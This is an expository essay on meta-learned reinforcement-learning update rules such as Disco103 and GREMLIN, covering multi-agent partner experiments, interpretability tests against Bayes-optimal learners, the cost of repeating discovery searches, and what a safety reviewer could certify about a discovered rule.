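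Less of the shift came back through the partner under Disco103 than under MAPPO. The difference was 23% of the original shift in a formation-flying task and 33% in a navigation task, with 12 pairs of runs per task. This is good evidence that the two systems respond differently to a change in a partner. It doesn't show which part of Disco103 causes the difference, because the two systems also differ in what they predict and how they store experience.

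### The four pairings

DiscoRL's search used only single agents, so a partner that is also learning is a new condition for Disco103. In the navigation task, the agents must be at their goals at the same time. Luo and Li trained 12 teams for 131,080 steps, and their return rose by 1.066 on average.

That looks like a success for Disco103, but both agents had changed, and the partner might have done most of the improving. The researchers therefore saved both agents before and after training and tested all four combinations. Let $J_{10}$ be the return when the trained Disco103 agent plays with the untrained partner, $J_{01}$ the return for the reverse, and $J_{00}$ and $J_{11}$ the returns when neither or both have trained. The team's gain then splits into three parts:

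$$J_{11} - J_{00} = (J_{10} - J_{00}) + (J_{01} - J_{00}) + (J_{11} - J_{10} - J_{01} + J_{00})$$

The total gain is the sum of the gain from the Disco103 agent's training alone, the gain from the partner's training alone, and the extra gain when the two trained agents play together. For example, if the four returns are $J_{00} = 0$, $J_{10} = -0.1$, $J_{01} = 0.5$ and $J_{11} = 1.1$, these parts are −0.1, 0.5 and 0.7.

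In the navigation runs, the Disco103 agent's own part of the team's gain was −0.119. The other two parts totaled 1.185, which is more than the whole gain.

The original partner in this comparison is untrained, which makes the loss hard to interpret. An agent that has learned to rely on its partner to stay out of the way could easily do worse with one that moves at random. Luo and Li also tested the agents with ten unfamiliar partners, most of which had some training. The average change was −0.036, with a 95% interval from −0.111 to 0.019, so there may have been no change. It is safer to conclude that the Disco103 agents learned nothing measurable that carried over to other partners, since the results don't establish that they got worse. Agents trained with MAPPO gained about 1.01 with the same partners.

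### A measured result and an inferred cause

Luo and Li suggest that Disco103 did badly because its updates take no account of how they change the partner's learning. An update affects an agent's later reward directly, by changing its own behaviour, and indirectly, by changing what the partner learns. If $x$ is one of the agent's parameters and $P$ is the partner's policy after its next update, the full effect on the reward $J$ is

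$$\frac{dJ}{dx} = \frac{\partial J}{\partial x} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial P}\,\frac{\partial P}{\partial x}$$

Suppose that raising $x$ by 1 directly lowers the agent's score by 1 point but also moves the partner's policy by 0.5, and that each unit of that movement adds 4 points to the agent's score. The direct effect is −1, but the full effect is $-1 + 4 \times 0.5 = 1$. A rule that includes only the direct effect would lower $x$, even though raising it increases the agent's score.

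The explanation is plausible, because nothing in a search that used single agents would have favored the second term. Luo and Li also showed, by exact calculation in small games, that leaving the term out changes the direction of the meta-gradient. But they only inferred, from these calculations, the returns and the responses to the shifts, that the missing term caused the poor result in navigation. They did not add the term to Disco103 to see whether the agent improved.

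Two of the researchers' own results count against this explanation. MAPPO also lacks such a term, yet its agents improved a great deal. And when the researchers trained for eight times as long, Disco103 overtook MAPPO while still lacking the term, with a team return of 1.83 against 1.74 and a gain with unfamiliar partners of 1.38 against 1.25. Slow learning would explain the short runs more simply, since the search for Disco103 used lifetimes of at least 20 million steps. Even after the longer training, though, Disco103's agents completed the task with unfamiliar partners in only 46% of episodes, compared with 95% for MAPPO's.

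Luo and Li propose as a further cause that a changing partner makes Disco103's 600-number prediction almost uninformative. They report that the prediction's entropy was 8.485 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and describe this as practically the maximum. But the maximum for 600 outcomes is $\ln 600$, or about 6.40 nats. A mix-up of units doesn't explain the discrepancy, because the maximum in bits is 9.23. The figure must be wrong as described, so it can't support their explanation.

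### Two predictions that could have failed

Luo and Li also propose that Disco103 depends on a partner that learns from their shared experience, and that this dependence grows with the physical force between the agents. They tested this in the formation-flying task, where the leading agent's wake shelters the other from the wind. The partner learned from flights with the first agent in half of the 288 runs, and from flights in a separate simulation in the other half. They also varied the strength of the wake's effect, with 1 as the normal value. The table gives the average team return over all of training.

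| Wake effect | Disco103, shared experience | Disco103, separate experience | MAPPO, shared experience | MAPPO, separate experience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 0.55 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | −0.34 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| 1 | 0.31 | −0.44 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 1.5 | 0.30 | −0.49 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

The gap between Disco103's two columns grows with the wake effect, as the proposal predicts. But when the researchers switched the wake effect off, the gap was still 0.47, about 60% of the 0.79 gap at the strongest setting. Something other than the force must therefore account for much of the dependence. One possibility is the reward, which still depended on flying well together.

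For the other prediction, the researchers fixed their analysis before they collected the data. They tested whether the response to a small shift, measured early in training, would help forecast how well an agent would do with unfamiliar partners after about a million steps. They fitted a forecasting formula to 32 runs, froze it and applied it to 48 new ones. Adding the early response to five ordinary measures of early performance made essentially no difference to the forecast's accuracy.

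The failed forecast doesn't count against the explanation as it usually would, because the measurement was unreliable. When the researchers repeated it for the Disco103 agents, the correlation between the two results was 0.12 in formation flying and −0.07 in navigation. Results this inconsistent can't be used to forecast anything else. The average difference between Disco103 and MAPPO may still be real, because averaging over runs removes much of the noise.

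### Does the rule reflect its training environments?

Researchers often attribute a rule's weakness to the environments used in its meta-training. *GREMLIN* offers a testable explanation of this kind. Its sixteen random games all have four actions and last exactly 128 steps. Half of the reward depends on whether the agent's action matches the choice of a fixed random network, so the agent gets useful feedback at every step. The other half is a random score for the state the agent reaches.

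The resulting rule did well on games like these. On four new games from the same generator, its agents got 96% of the way from random play to the score of DQN, a classic hand-designed algorithm. They also outscored Disco103's agents on nine of the sixteen training games, though this comparison used only two agents per game.

GREMLIN's agents scored below DQN on each of six tasks designed by people. In Acrobot, an agent has to swing a jointed arm upwards by building momentum, and it loses a point at every step until it succeeds. GREMLIN's agents averaged −227, compared with −97 for Disco103 and −82 for DQN. After 500,000 steps, GREMLIN's agents had hardly ever succeeded, but after 4 million steps, four of the five had learned to swing the arm up.

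The suggested reason is that games with constant feedback and short episodes give the search few examples in which an agent must plan far ahead. If so, the same search on games with delayed rewards should produce a rule that learns Acrobot faster, but nobody has yet run it. Comparing GREMLIN with Disco103 is a poor substitute, because DiscoRL's search also used far more experience and trained larger agents on images. The choice of training games may also have biased the comparison with DQN in DQN's favour, because every game had to be one that a close relative of DQN could learn quickly.

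### Using the method where the answer is known

Researchers can test an interpretation method on a system whose correct description they already know. Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, did this with recurrent networks that learn through their activations, as RL² does. They chose 14 tasks whose best possible behaviour can be calculated. Ten were prediction tasks, and four were bandit tasks, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between two options with unknown payoffs. They meta-trained ten networks on each task, in episodes of 20 steps.

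In one of the simplest tasks, the network watches flips of a biased coin and predicts the next one. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the best prediction after $h$ heads and $t$ tails is

$$P(\text{heads}) = \frac{h+1}{h+t+2}$$

After two heads and one tail, this gives 0.6, whatever the order of the flips. An ideal learner therefore needs to remember only the two counts. After 20 flips, there are 21 possible pairs of counts but 1,048,576 possible sequences. A network could remember the entire sequence and still make perfect predictions, so perfect predictions wouldn't show that it had learned to remember only the counts.

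The trained networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from the ideal. To compare the internal states, the researchers used the computer science concept of simulation. One system simulates another if every state of the second can be matched to a state of the first so that the two systems move through matching states and give the same outputs. If each system simulates the other, their computations are equivalent.

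Mikulik and colleagues trained a small network to do the matching and measured errors in both states and outputs. The ideal learner simulated the trained networks very well. In the reverse direction, the outputs often didn't match, probably because the networks remembered something about order. Heads–tails–heads and tails–heads–heads give the ideal learner the same counts but may leave a network in two different states, so the counts alone don't determine which one to choose.

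The study also included untrained networks as a control. In the bandit tasks, the researchers could match even these networks' states to the ideal learner's with little error. A large random network tends to reach a different state after every sequence, so its state contains the counts in a scrambled form, and a flexible enough matching network can unscramble them. Low error in the states is therefore weak evidence unless the outputs match too. Any probe, including those for DiscoRL's predictions, could have the same problem, and running it on an untrained network is an easy check.

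Kuo, Dabney and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation*, repeated the comparison on harder tasks, such as bandits whose payoffs change over time. Ordinary meta-trained agents could again behave optimally without learning the compact ideal state. Agents that also had to predict their next observations and rewards came closer to that state.

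In one task, the agent chose among eleven options. One of the first ten gave a reward of 5 and the other nine gave 1. The eleventh gave at most 1, but the size of its reward revealed which option gave 5. The ordinary agents struggled with tasks that required them to seek information like this. So whether a network learns the textbook solution depends on its training, even when that solution is the best available.

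*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (Chen, Callaway and colleagues, 2026) describes a network that selects which computations to perform before choosing between two or three snacks. At each step, it can either get a noisy estimate of one snack's value, for a small penalty, or stop and choose. The best strategy for this task is already known, and the network's behaviour resembled it. For example, the network concentrated on the two best snacks and on those it had examined least.

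The ideal model tracks an estimate of each snack's value and how certain that estimate is. Probes could read all of these numbers from the network's memory almost perfectly, but the untrained networks showed that such success doesn't prove much. The researchers therefore made two more specific predictions about how the memory should change.

The first prediction was that the memory would end up in the same place whichever snack the network examined first. The second was that each new estimate would move the memory less than the one before. For example, if the initial guess is as reliable as a single estimate, the ideal model moves halfway towards the first new estimate, a third of the way towards the next and a quarter of the way towards the one after that. The network's steps did shrink. The order of examination still had some effect, though less than it might have, which fits the extra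 memory that Mikulik and colleagues found.

All three studies concern networks whose weights stay fixed while they learn, so they test methods but provide no direct evidence about rules such as Disco103. Some answers are also known for rules that change parameters, such as the best momentum settings for linear regression. Researchers could create more known answers by training a meta-network to imitate Adam with an unusual feature added, then asking a colleague who doesn't know the feature to find it. A method that missed the planted feature could easily miss one that a search had produced.

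### Repeating the discovery

The only direct way to test whether a mechanism depends on its random start is to repeat the search. Mikulik and colleagues trained ten networks on each task, and the networks differed early in meta-training but all converged on nearly the same behaviour. This is reassuring, but those tasks had a known best solution that the networks could reach. Repeated searches for a rule to train agents on many different games may have no such solution to converge on.

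A single run shows very little about how common a mechanism is. If a mechanism appears in all $n$ independent runs, we can be 95% confident that the share of runs that produce it is at least $0.05^{1/n}$.

| Runs, all with the mechanism | Share of all runs that have it, at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |

The compute required usually limits researchers to the first row. Ten searches as small as *GREMLIN*'s would take more than 6,000 GPU-hours. The same paper reports that discovering Disco103 took 2,048 of Google's processor cores 60 hours, or about 123,000 core-hours. Ten such searches would take more than a million core-hours.

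Training many agents doesn't solve this problem. Luo and Li's study includes more than 1,800 runs, but nearly all of those with Disco103 used one set of released weights. These runs give a quite precise estimate of how that rule behaves, but they can't show that the results apply to discovered rules in general, even though the study presents them as laws. GREMLIN is careful to claim only that one search succeeded.

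A mechanism may recur without being useful, because all the runs may share a network design that makes it unavoidable. The recurrent optimizers, for example, had to clip because their memory values were limited. If a second search produces a different mechanism, the explanation of the first rule may still be correct, and it is the one that matters to someone who plans to use only that rule.

Smaller searches are a reasonable compromise. Researchers could run ten small searches with the same design, see which mechanisms recur and look for them in the rule that the large search found. They would still have to check that a mechanism found in small searches also appears in large ones.

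### What a safety reviewer could certify

*Discovering State-of-the-art Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Oh, Farquhar and colleagues, 2025) suggests that automated methods may lead the design of reinforcement-learning algorithms in future. People would then need to decide whether a discovered rule is safe to use for training other systems. DiscoRL's developers have released Disco103's weights and code, so an outside reviewer can already run most of these tests on it. The main exception is repeating the discovery, because of its cost.

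A reviewer could certify some facts from the rule's form alone. For example, LPO's penalty meets the conditions of the mirror-learning theorem whatever the network's weights are. The certificate would have to specify the exact code as well as the weights, since shifting one index by a single step substantially changed Disco103's results.

A reviewer could also certify a limit on the failure rate. If 300 lifetimes drawn at random from a stated set of tasks all go well, the failure rate on those tasks is below 1% with 95% confidence. This bound does not cover tasks outside the set or longer lifetimes. From short navigation runs, a reviewer would have judged Disco103 much worse than MAPPO, but from long ones would have ranked it slightly higher on returns and much lower on completed tasks. When several agents learn together, the reviewer should also test each one with unfamiliar partners, because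 the team score can rise even when one agent has learned little.

Certifying that a rule contains no harmful mechanism would be much harder, because interventions test only the mechanisms that somebody has thought of. Proving that the rule is equivalent to a well-understood one would be better, and Mikulik and colleagues hope that such comparisons will eventually let findings about one agent apply safely to a whole class of agents. They point out, however, that it is difficult to find test sequences that cover enough of what an agent might experience. A mechanism that becomes active only in rare conditions could stay inactive throughout the test.

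Even a perfect match with the ideal learner would not guarantee caution, so a reviewer who wants caution has to test for it separately. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), a Bayes-optimal agent considers only the average return and acts in unfamiliar situations as if it knew how uncertain they were. Given a choice between a certain 10 points and an even chance of gaining 121 or losing 100, it takes the gamble because the average is 10.5. The paper describes ways to meta-train agents that are more sensitive to risk and to gaps in their knowledge.

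All the agents trained with a rule may share its flaws. If a hundred companies each trained an agent with Disco103 and found no problem, a reviewer shouldn't count that as a hundred separate successes, because one flaw could affect all the agents if their circumstances changed together.
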